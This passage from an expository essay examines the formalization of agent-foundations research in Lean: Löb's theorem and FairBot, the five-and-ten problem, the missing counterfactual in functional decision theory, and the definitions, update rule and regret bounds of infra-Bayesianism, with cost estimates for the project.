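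FairBot's choice sometimes depends on a proof that another program's search fails. Barasz and colleagues could give their programs stronger axioms for such cases, but stronger axioms don't help when the obstacle is the length of the proof. Among the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues study most closely, two of the 36 pairings depend on an open question about how long these proofs have to be. For those two, the Lean theorems give the outcome for each possible answer. The theory also shows that two FairBots cooperate when k is large enough, but it doesn't give an explicit value. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding one as an open problem.

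### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem makes FairBot's hopeful conclusion come true, and it can do the same for a harmful one. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of the game. It searches for proofs of statements of this form:

(take five → get x) and (take ten → get y)

If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks sensible, but consider the statement P:

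(take five → get 5) and (take ten → get 0)

1. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. An "if … then" statement with a false first part counts as true in logic, so the second half of P is true too.
4. This shows that □P → P, and the program's own logic can follow the argument.
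5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the five.

The argument assumes that the program searches long enough to find the proof. Nothing in it is false, because the program really doesn't take the ten. "Take ten → get 0" is a spurious counterfactual, true only because its first part is false. Lean accepts the same reasoning:

```lean
-- STATEMENT. "oneChoice" assumes that taking five rules out taking ten,
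-- and "h" assumes that the agent takes five.
theorem spurious (takesFive takesTen getsNothing : Prop)
    (oneChoice : takesFive → ¬ takesTen) (h : takesFive) :
    -- Then, if the agent takes ten, it gets nothing.
    takesTen → getsNothing := by
  -- PROOF. Assume that it takes ten. This contradicts the assumptions,
  -- and anything follows from a contradiction.
  intro ten
  exact absurd ten (oneChoice h)
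```

The proof would still work if we replaced "gets nothing" with "gets a million dollars". Formalizing the whole five-and-ten argument would therefore confirm the difficulty but not remove it. Each step is valid, and the mistake was to use the arrow to express "what would I get if I took the ten?" In a footnote on self-referential sentences, Gross and colleagues warn that their "if" is logical, not counterfactual. They need only the logical "if", and so does FairBot, because it follows a fixed rule without evaluating what would happen if it acted differently.

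One known repair is to have the program "play chicken" with its own logic. It first searches for a proof that it won't take a given action, and takes that action if it finds one. A sound logic then can't prove that the program won't take the ten. The logic also can't prove "take ten → get 0", because it can prove "take ten → get 10" from the rules, and the two together would prove that the program doesn't take the ten. With unlimited search, the program takes the ten.

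This doesn't always work. In Abram Demski's troll bridge problem, a troll destroys a bridge if an agent crosses it and the agent's logic is inconsistent. Even if the agent plays chicken, Löb's theorem lets it prove that the troll will destroy the bridge if it crosses. So the agent doesn't cross, even though its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe.

### The gap in functional decision theory

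Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017, largely to handle agents that others can predict. Their best-known example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

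Causal decision theory considers only what the choice itself can cause. Since the boxes are already full or empty, the theory recommends taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an accurate predictor may have run the same decision procedure as the agent. They therefore ask what would happen if that procedure had a different output wherever it runs. If the output were "one box", the predictor would have foreseen this and the agent would get the million.

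In general, the theory recommends the action a with the highest value of

sum over outcomes o of: P(o, if my algorithm's output were a) × U(o)

The utility function U is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the sum is ordinary arithmetic. Only the probability of an outcome "if my algorithm's output were a" is undefined. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would follow if it were different is like asking what would follow if 7 were not prime.

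Yudkowsky and Soares represent the algorithm's output as a node in a dependency graph. They change the value at that node and recalculate everything that depends on it. This works given a graph, but they have no general method for constructing one and treat that problem as open.

A Lean version, simplified to leave out probabilities, shows where the definition stops, with `sorry` in place of the missing part.

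```lean
variable {World Program Action : Type}

-- THE GAP. How would world w be if program p returned action a?
def ifOutputWere (w : World) (p : Program) (a : Action) : World := sorry

-- DEFINITION. Action a is right if no other action b would lead to
-- a more valuable world.
def RightChoice (value : World → Int)
    (w : World) (p : Program) (a : Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ b : Action, value (ifOutputWere w p b) ≤ value (ifOutputWere w p a)
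```

Lean would accept almost anything in place of `sorry`. For example, we could put `w` there, which would mean that the world is the same whatever the program does. The definition would then be complete, and we could prove in Lean that every action is right.

### Testing candidate definitions

Researchers have suggested several ways to fill the gap. These four give different results on the two problems above:

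| Meaning of "if the output were a" | Five-and-ten | Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent can prove from "the output is a" | may take five | may also rely on a spurious proof |
| The same, but the agent plays chicken first | takes ten, with unlimited search | takes one box, with unlimited search |
| Whatever is probable given "the output is a" | takes ten, unless "take ten" has probability zero | takes one box, unless one of the actions has probability zero |
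| Whatever follows from changing a point in a graph | takes ten | takes one box only if the graph gives agent and predictor the same point |

The third definition needs probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or disproved. Logical induction, which Levine describes, can supply them by pricing statements like stocks, so that no trader with limited computing power and bounded risk can make unlimited profits. But a probability can reflect a mere correlation, and the definition doesn't apply to actions that the agent is sure it won't take.

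#### Checking the proofs

The simplest use of a proof assistant would be to check the entries in such a table. This is worth doing because arguments with Löb's theorem are easy to get wrong, and Duclaux and colleagues found a mistake in a published one. But the arguments in the table are short, and people already agree on most of them. Checking them would probably lead to a few repairs without changing anyone's mind about which theory is right.

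#### Comparing rival definitions

Researchers would gain more by testing every definition on the same formally stated problems. Papers on decision theory often describe a problem in words, and each theory's supporters then translate it in their own way. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this in their library, where every pair of programs in their experiments must have either a proved outcome or a stated open case. A similar library for decision theories could require an entry for each definition on each problem, including the awkward ones.

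Formalization could also show when definitions that look different are equivalent. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that the FairBot from the work on robust cooperation is equivalent to Slepnev's FairBot and to a condition by James Payor. This is some evidence that FairBot is a natural concept, much as the equivalence of Turing machines and Church's lambda calculus is evidence that computability is.

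#### Exposing hidden assumptions

The largest gain would probably come from writing down the requirements a definition has to satisfy, such as giving each action only one result. The logical arrow fails this requirement, because an agent that takes the five can prove both "take ten → get 0" and "take ten → get 10".

It also seems reasonable that the answer should not depend on how a program is written. If the predictor runs a rewritten copy of the agent's code that always gives the same output as the original, the agent should still take one box. Similarly, Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms.

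But this requirement would be too strong if it made a definition depend only on outputs. Suppose a program chooses one box in each of two worlds. In the first, the predictor runs the program and fills the closed box because the answer is "one box". In the second, the predictor fills the box without examining the program. Every part gives the same output in both worlds. But if the program had taken both boxes, it would have got $1,000 in the first world and $1,001,000 in the second. So a satisfactory definition has to consider how each output comes about, without depending on every detail of the code.

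Functional decision theory assumes an answer to the question of when two pieces of code are running the same algorithm. A person can notice this assumption without a computer, but in Lean they would have to answer the question before they could state what the theory recommends for a rewritten predictor. A proof assistant could also check whether a proposed list of requirements is inconsistent. If it is, the result would be an impossibility theorem like Arrow's, and researchers would have to decide which requirement to give up.

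### Could a formal definition come too early?

The main objection is that a formal definition can entrench the wrong concept. Once people have built a large library on that definition, they have a reason to keep it and to study whatever it handles well. A commenter on Altair's research agenda, writing about feedback on research, warned that pressure to be fast and legible leads people to do science "under the streetlight", where it is easiest to see. The same worry applies to proof assistants. The largest formalization in this area covers FairBot and its relatives, which don't require the missing definition.

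Readers can also mistake an arbitrary definition of "if the output were a" for a result because the kernel accepts it. Li's axiom about preferences also compiled, even though it was faulty.

The best reply is that researchers can use formal definitions to find flaws in their concepts. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) describes writing formal definitions and testing them against examples such as a ball rolling down a hill and a bottle cap that keeps water in. When a generalization no longer fits an example, Altair analyses the example again. A vague concept is harder to test this way, because its supporters can adjust it to fit each case.

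Other formalization projects support the reply. Buzzard's team replaced its definition of a scheme twice, and Zalta revised his theory after Kirchner found a contradiction. But Buzzard's team knew what a scheme was supposed to be, and Zalta could decide how to change his own theory. Researchers who disagree about what "would" means have no comparable way to settle the question.

Formalizers can reduce the risk from a changed definition by leaving the definition of "if the output were a" open in the code, as Commelin's team did with the Breen–Deligne chain. A decision theory library could list the properties the definition should have and let each user supply one. Its theorems would then have the form "under any definition with these properties, the theory recommends taking one box", and they would still hold after a change of definition as long as the new one had the properties.

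## What would formalizing infra-Bayesianism take, and what might it change?

Functional decision theory is hard to formalize because nobody has defined what would happen if an algorithm's output were different. The foundations of infra-Bayesianism aren't missing any such definition. Kosoy and Appel have written out their definitions and proofs at length, so someone could start translating them into Lean now, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have done so.

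Kosoy and Appel do not seem to have said publicly whether they would want a computer-checked formalization of infra-Bayesianism. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy hopes that the theory will eventually allow formal proofs that a method for aligning AI systems works. The appeal doesn't mention proof assistants, so "formal" probably means ordinary mathematical proof.

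### The definitions, with an urn

The basic idea of the theory already appears in a small example.

An urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is either blue or yellow. The agent knows nothing about how the colors of those two were chosen. A host draws a ball and looks at it. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize worth 1. Otherwise the host announces "not yellow", and the agent bets on red or blue and wins the same prize if the bet is right.

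| Blue balls in the urn | Chance of red | Chance of blue | Chance of yellow | Chance of winning with a plan to bet on red | Chance of winning with a plan to bet on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A Bayesian agent would give each row a probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its limits). Here the credal set consists of the three rows and all their mixtures.

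The worst-case expectation of a payoff is its lowest expected value over the credal set. It is 1/3 for the plan to bet on red and 2/3 for the plan to bet on blue, so the agent plans to bet on blue.

#### Why the agent needs an added constant

Now the host announces "not yellow". The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each row separately. The chance of red becomes 1, 1/2 or 1/3, and the chance of blue becomes 0, 1/2 or 2/3. The worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent switches to red. But an agent that always switches like this is following the plan to bet on red, which guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning.

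Kosoy and Appel avoid this by adding a constant to each distribution. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m gives each outcome a weight of zero or more and b is a number that is also zero or more. The weights don't have to add up to 1. The value of a payoff f is

m(f) + b

where m(f) is the sum of each outcome's weight times its payoff. When the host rules out yellow, the agent removes the weight on yellow from m and adds to b whatever yellow would have contributed to the expected payoff.

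| Blue balls in the urn | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Constant b | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst cases are still 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent bets on blue as planned. The constant is large in the row where betting on blue looks hopeless, because the agent would probably have won the prize already if the urn had no blue balls.

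The full update rule also rescales the result. Suppose the agent observes an event L and would have received the payoff g outside L. Each pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → ( m restricted to L, b + m(g outside L) − c ) / P

Here c is the worst-case value of getting 0 inside L and g outside it, and c + P is the worst-case value if the 0 is replaced by 1. In the urn, c is 0, because there may be no yellow balls, and c + P is 1, so P is 1 and rescaling changes nothing.

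If yellow paid nothing, all the constants would be 0, and the agent would bet on red both before and after the announcement. An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation can therefore depend on what it would have received if it had observed something else. This never happens with a single probability distribution, because the unobserved part adds the same amount to every option.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues turned these rules into a working program for simple repeated choices. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents when part of its environment was left unspecified, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. The program doesn't check any of the theory's theorems.

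#### Infradistributions

Two different sets of a-measures can give the same worst-case value for every payoff. For example, if a set contains (m, b), adding (m, b + 0.1) changes none of these values, because the new pair is never the worst case. To have exactly one set for each state of belief, Kosoy and Appel add every pair that makes no difference. They call this the upper completion.

Some of the added pairs have negative weights. For example, the pair with a weight of −0.3 on red and a constant of 0.3 has the value 0.3 − 0.3 × (payoff for red). This is never below zero, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so adding the pair to a member of the set never lowers that member's value. Pairs that can have negative weights but never a negative value are called sa-measures.

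An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures with these properties:

- It is nonempty, closed, convex and equal to its own upper completion.
- Its minimal members, the ones that upper completion could not have added, have no negative weights.
- Its worst-case value is uniformly continuous, so small changes in a payoff cause only small changes in the value.
- A payoff of 0 everywhere has the value 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere has the value 1.

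### How the theory changed without a proof assistant

These definitions have changed since Kosoy and Appel first posted them, and few outsiders could help. One reader commented on a later post about physicalism that newcomers are "immediately hit with a giant wall of math".

#### When two measures are close

The original definitions used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, in which the distance between two measures is the work it takes to turn one into the other by moving weight around. Appel later replaced it with weak convergence, under which measures approach a limit if the expected value of every continuous payoff approaches its value under that limit.

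For probability distributions on the spaces the theory uses, the two notions agree, but they can differ when weights can be negative and arbitrarily large. For example, a measure might have a weight of 100 at the point 0.0001 and a weight of −100 at 0. Moving one onto the other takes only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 units of work, so the measure is close to zero in the metric. But the expected value of the payoff √x is 100 × 0.01 = 1. With larger weights placed closer together, the work can shrink towards zero while the expected value stays at 1.

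A proof assistant would probably have exposed this early. The theory needs the expected value of a continuous payoff to depend continuously on the measure, and with the old metric nobody could have proved that in Lean.

#### Which pairs to add

The upper completion depends on which payoffs are allowed. If payoffs could be any number from zero upwards, a payoff of 2 for red would give the pair above a value of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Adding that pair would then change the worst case, so the completion could add only pairs without negative weights.

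Limiting payoffs to between 0 and 1 gives a neat correspondence between sets and worst-case values. With unlimited payoffs, there is no reason to normalize at 1 rather than 10. Appel recalls that the two of them changed their minds about three times over which version to use, as new results favoured one or the other.

Both versions are consistent, so checking them in a proof assistant could not have settled which to use, but it could have shown which theorems depend on the choice. A formalizer could leave the allowed payoffs unspecified and list only the properties each proof needs. Commelin's team came across a simpler complex by listing properties in this way.

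Kosoy's later work on logic and physicalism uses another object, the ultracontribution. This is a set of measures, each with total mass at most 1 and no added constant. Anyone formalizing the whole theory would have to prove how these objects are related.

#### A gap in a proof about learning

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later series of posts, reintroduces the theory in a mathematically simpler setting. The accompanying proofs use credal sets without added constants, break one of the original arguments into several lemmas, and replace much of another.

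One of these proofs has a gap that a formalization would expose. An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true hypothesis. The agent learns a list of hypotheses if, whichever one is true, its regret tends to zero as it gives more and more weight to the distant future. The theorem states that if some agent learns the whole list, then so does any agent that does as well as possible on average over the list, provided every hypothesis has positive probability.

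The proof assumes that such an agent fails to learn some hypothesis, so its regret on that hypothesis does not tend to zero. It then treats the regret as tending to a positive number. But the regret might have no limit, for instance if it keeps alternating between 0 and 0.2.

An easy repair is to look only at the cases where the regret is 0.2, since the average regret over the list is then too high for an optimal agent. A formalizer working in Lean would have to make this repair, because "does not tend to zero" does not imply that another limit exists. The theorem would still hold, as most did in the earlier cases.

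#### A logic without a home

Kosoy also proposed an infra-Bayesian logic, in which statements stand for sets of possible beliefs and joining two statements with "and" gives the overlap of their sets. She hoped to use it to describe hypotheses in a formal language, so that an agent could favour those with short descriptions.

The proposal requires "and" to be continuous, but it isn't. The beliefs "the outcome is exactly 1/n" and "the outcome is exactly 0" contradict each other for every n, so their overlap contains only the empty measure, which gives no weight to anything. As n grows, the first belief approaches the second. But "exactly 0" does not contradict itself, so the overlap jumps at the limit.

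Kosoy added a correction to the proposal. Researchers she later advised on the logic tried several other categories (kinds of space together with the maps allowed between them) and found none that works for the full logic, though a restricted version for finite sets works.

Formalization would very likely have exposed this problem before any other in the theory. Anyone defining a model of the logic in Lean would have had to prove that "and" is continuous before going further. People would still have had to find a category that works.

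#### Is a bigger universe always better?

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) extended the theory to an agent that is part of the universe it reasons about. Such an agent's preferences depend on which computations the universe runs. In the 2021 version, they had to obey a monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy explained in the comments that the destruction of the universe would then always be the worst possible outcome. About a year later, she called the principle's apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

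*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the rule for working out which computations the universe runs. The change makes a significant part of the 2021 post obsolete. It also has a drawback: ruling something out can make new conclusions possible, which normally should not happen. Suppose a computation has two possible answers and the agent's theory of physics allows only one state of the universe. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes that the universe isn't running the computation. If it then rules out one of the answers, it concludes that the universe *is* running it.

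Lean would have helped with the 2025 revision, though it would not have revealed the problem with monotonicity any sooner, because Kosoy and Appel had derived the principle themselves and discussed it at length. Several proofs in a related post on quantum mechanics rely on monotonicity, and the revision leaves reworking that subject to future research. If those proofs were in Lean, changing the principle would produce an error at every step that no longer works.

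#### An informal condition

The theory's treatment of predictors is also still imprecise. Kosoy and Appel translate a problem with a predictor into one where the environment responds only to the agent's actions. They include a hypothesis for each possible prediction, under which the agent receives a very high reward, called Nirvana, if it contradicts that prediction. An agent that plans for the worst case can then usually ignore predictions that its plan would contradict.

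The translation sometimes changes the problem. Suppose a driver rescues a hitchhiker from the desert only after predicting that the hitchhiker will pay in town, and the prediction is right 99% of the time. Surviving is worth 0.4 to a hitchhiker who pays and 0.5 to one who doesn't, and dying is worth 0. The expected value is therefore 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 for paying and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for refusing.

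In the translated problem, a hitchhiker who intends to pay must also consider the hypothesis that the driver predicted a refusal. Under that hypothesis, the hitchhiker reaches town, and so Nirvana, only 1% of the time. If Nirvana is worth 100, this hypothesis has a value of 1, and the worst case for paying is still 0.396. If Nirvana is worth only 1, which Appel prefers for other reasons, the worst case falls to 0.01. Paying is still the better choice, but only slightly, and Appel notes that slightly different problems lead to the wrong choice.

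Appel's condition for a faithful translation is roughly that if the predictor gets an agent's choice wrong, the agent should have a good chance of proving the prediction wrong. A formalizer would have to specify how high that chance must be, and an exact answer could well be a new result.

### What Lean has and what is missing

A formalizer could build on the probability theory in Lean's Mathlib library, which already includes Markov kernels and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. A Markov kernel gives a probability distribution over what happens next for each current situation. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) explains that kernels play a larger role in Mathlib than in most textbooks. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines these step-by-step probabilities into a single distribution over infinite histories, which describes an agent's whole future.

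| What the theory needs | State of the Lean libraries |
|---|---|
| Expected values, Markov kernels, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem | in Mathlib |
| Weak convergence | in Mathlib for ordinary measures; negative weights would probably need more work |
| Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent acting over time | formalized outside Mathlib |
| Pairs with an added constant, upper completions, infradistributions | apparently missing |
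| Kernels that return infradistributions, the update rule | apparently missing |
| Regret and learning with credal sets | apparently missing |

*formal-mathfin*, a Lean library for mathematical finance, covers risk measures. Many of these are worst-case expected losses over a set of distributions, so some of the library's code might be reusable for infra-Bayesianism. A formalizer should check each theorem first, since the library's own records list 19 results that are weaker than their names suggest.

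Some of Mathlib's theorems have no infra-Bayesian counterpart. For example, the order in which we average over ordinary independent events doesn't matter, but it can matter when we take worst cases. Suppose an agent wins if two coins match. One coin is fair, and the agent knows nothing about the other. If the fair coin comes first, the worst case is that the unknown coin always lands the other way, so the agent's worst-case chance of winning is 0. If the unknown coin comes first, the fair coin matches it half the time, so the chance is 1/2.

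The disintegration theorem also fails. In ordinary probability, it splits a joint distribution into a distribution for one variable and a kernel for the other. Proofs that use it would need new arguments as well as new definitions.

### How large would the project be?

The best comparison is de Finetti's theorem, by which a sequence of observations whose order doesn't matter behaves like flips of a coin with a randomly chosen bias. Like infra-Bayesianism, it needs measure theory on infinite sequences. Freer (2026) reports in *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* that the work took a little under three months, with extensive use of AI models, and came to about 43,500 lines of Lean and 667 theorems and lemmas. Each of the three proofs needed material that Mathlib lacked.

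That makes about 65 lines per theorem (43,500 ÷ 667). *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an AI-driven Lean project on the mathematics of learning, has 21,522 lines and 354 theorems, or about 61 lines per theorem.

The post that defines infradistributions has 24 numbered theorems, propositions and corollaries. We have to guess how many formal lemmas each would need. With 10 to 25, the arithmetic is:

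- Basic theory, low estimate: 24 × 10 × 65 = 15,600 lines
- Basic theory, high estimate: 24 × 25 × 65 = 39,000 lines
- One regret bound, if it is as long as an average de Finetti proof: 43,500 ÷ 3 = 14,500 lines
- Total: about 30,000 to 54,000 lines

At Freer's pace of about 14,500 lines a month, one person with similar skills and tools would need two to four months. Kosoy's group spent about $400,000 in a year, or roughly $17,000 per person per month if divided between two people. At that rate, the work would cost $34,000 to $68,000. If agents wrote the code for about 77 cents a line, as in the formalization of the algebraic combinatorics textbook, the computing would cost $23,000 to $42,000. That estimate could be much too high, since the Fermat run cost only about 2 cents a line.

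The estimate leaves out physicalism, the logic and most of the work on learning. It also leaves out the time Kosoy or Appel would have to spend confirming that the Lean versions of the basic post's 14 numbered definitions match what they intended.

### Three targets

A formalizer could start with the results that everything else uses and finish with one that says something about how an agent performs.

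#### Sets and worst-case values

We can describe an infradistribution as a set of pairs (m, b) or as a function that gives each payoff its worst-case value. Each description determines the other, by the duality theorem. The function's value for a payoff f is the lowest value of m(f) + b over all pairs in the set. The set consists of exactly the pairs for which m(f) + b is at least the function's value for every payoff f.

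The function must be concave, meaning that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values. In the urn, a prize for blue alone and a prize for yellow alone are each worth 0 in the worst case. But half a prize for each is worth 1/3, because two of the three balls are certainly blue or yellow. A single probability distribution cannot represent this gain from hedging.

With finitely many outcomes, the function takes only a few lines to define in Lean:

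```lean
import Mathlib

-- A payoff gives every outcome in X a number from 0 to 1.
def Payoffs (X : Type) : Set (X → ℝ) :=
  {f | ∀ x, 0 ≤ f x ∧ f x ≤ 1}

-- DEFINITION. "value f" is the worst-case expectation of the payoff f.
structure Infradistribution (X : Type) [Fintype X] where
  value : (X → ℝ) → ℝ
  -- Getting 0 everywhere is worth 0, and getting 1 everywhere is worth 1.
  zero : value (fun _ => 0) = 0
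  one : value (fun _ => 1) = 1
  -- Raising a payoff never lowers its value.
  monotone : MonotoneOn value (Payoffs X)
  -- A mixture is worth at least the average of its parts.
  concave : ConcaveOn ℝ (Payoffs X) value
  -- Small changes in a payoff cause only small changes in its value.
  continuous : UniformContinuousOn value (Payoffs X)
```

This version of the definition doesn't specify how to treat payoffs outside the range from 0 to 1. Two functions that differ only on those payoffs would count as different infradistributions, even though they describe the same beliefs. The definition therefore needs another condition for the duality theorem to hold exactly.

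One direction of the original theorem has the opposite problem. It gives every payoff outside the range the value −∞, but also requires that raising a payoff never lowers its value, even outside the range. No function can meet both conditions as written, because a payoff of 2 everywhere would be worth less than a payoff of 1 everywhere. The preceding theorem makes the intended meaning clear.

We should expect formalization to confirm the theory, with a few repairs of this size. Appel thinks the more basic theorems about these sets are elementary and that somebody has probably proved more general versions already. If the formalizer leaves the range of payoffs open, the proof might show that one version of the upper completion needs fewer assumptions, which could lead to a redefinition.

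#### The update rule

The next target is the property that kept the agent betting on blue. Suppose the agent will receive f if it observes L and g otherwise. Then

value of the whole plan = c + P × (value of f after the update)

where c and P are the numbers from the update rule. Neither depends on f, so as long as P is positive, the best choice after the observation is also the best choice beforehand. In the urn, the equation for blue is 2/3 = 0 + 1 × 2/3. A related theorem says that updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once, provided that g stays the same.

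On paper, both results follow from a few lines of algebra, so formalization should confirm them. The case P = 0 will probably need some care because the update is undefined there. P = 0 means that, in the worst case, nothing the agent does after the observation matters.

This affects the theorem that an agent with several hypotheses can update each one separately and then reweight them, as in Bayes' rule. A hypothesis with P = 0 gets a weight of zero, so on paper it drops out. In Lean, the updated hypothesis doesn't exist and has to be excluded explicitly from the theorem. The fix is small, but software that uses the rule would need it too.

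#### A regret bound

A regret bound limits how much an agent loses while it is still learning. Many bounds for ordinary learning problems have the form

total regret after T rounds ≤ C × √T

for some constant C. The average regret per round is then at most C/√T, which is C/10 after 100 rounds and C/100 after 10,000.

In 2024, Kosoy published regret bounds for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the result. In her version, each option has a credal set instead of a single distribution, and regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best result it could have guaranteed. *Agent foundations* lists a later paper, from April 2025, on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. The bandit paper is probably the better one to formalize, because its agent doesn't have to plan over long histories. The choice of proof may matter too. *Exchangeability*,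 the documentation for Freer's project, describes one of the three proofs as needing much less background than the others.

This target is the most likely to need real repairs. Proofs of regret bounds combine many estimates, and a condition that holds for one distribution may fail for a set of them. Measurability, the question of which events can have a probability, is a likely source of problems. The minimum of infinitely many measurable functions isn't always measurable, and infra-Bayesian proofs take such minimums constantly. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* reports correcting a 2024 paper on a question of this kind.

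A formal proof could also help improve the constant C, as one helped Gouëzel and Shchur improve theirs. Halving C would let the agent reach the same guarantee in a quarter of the rounds.
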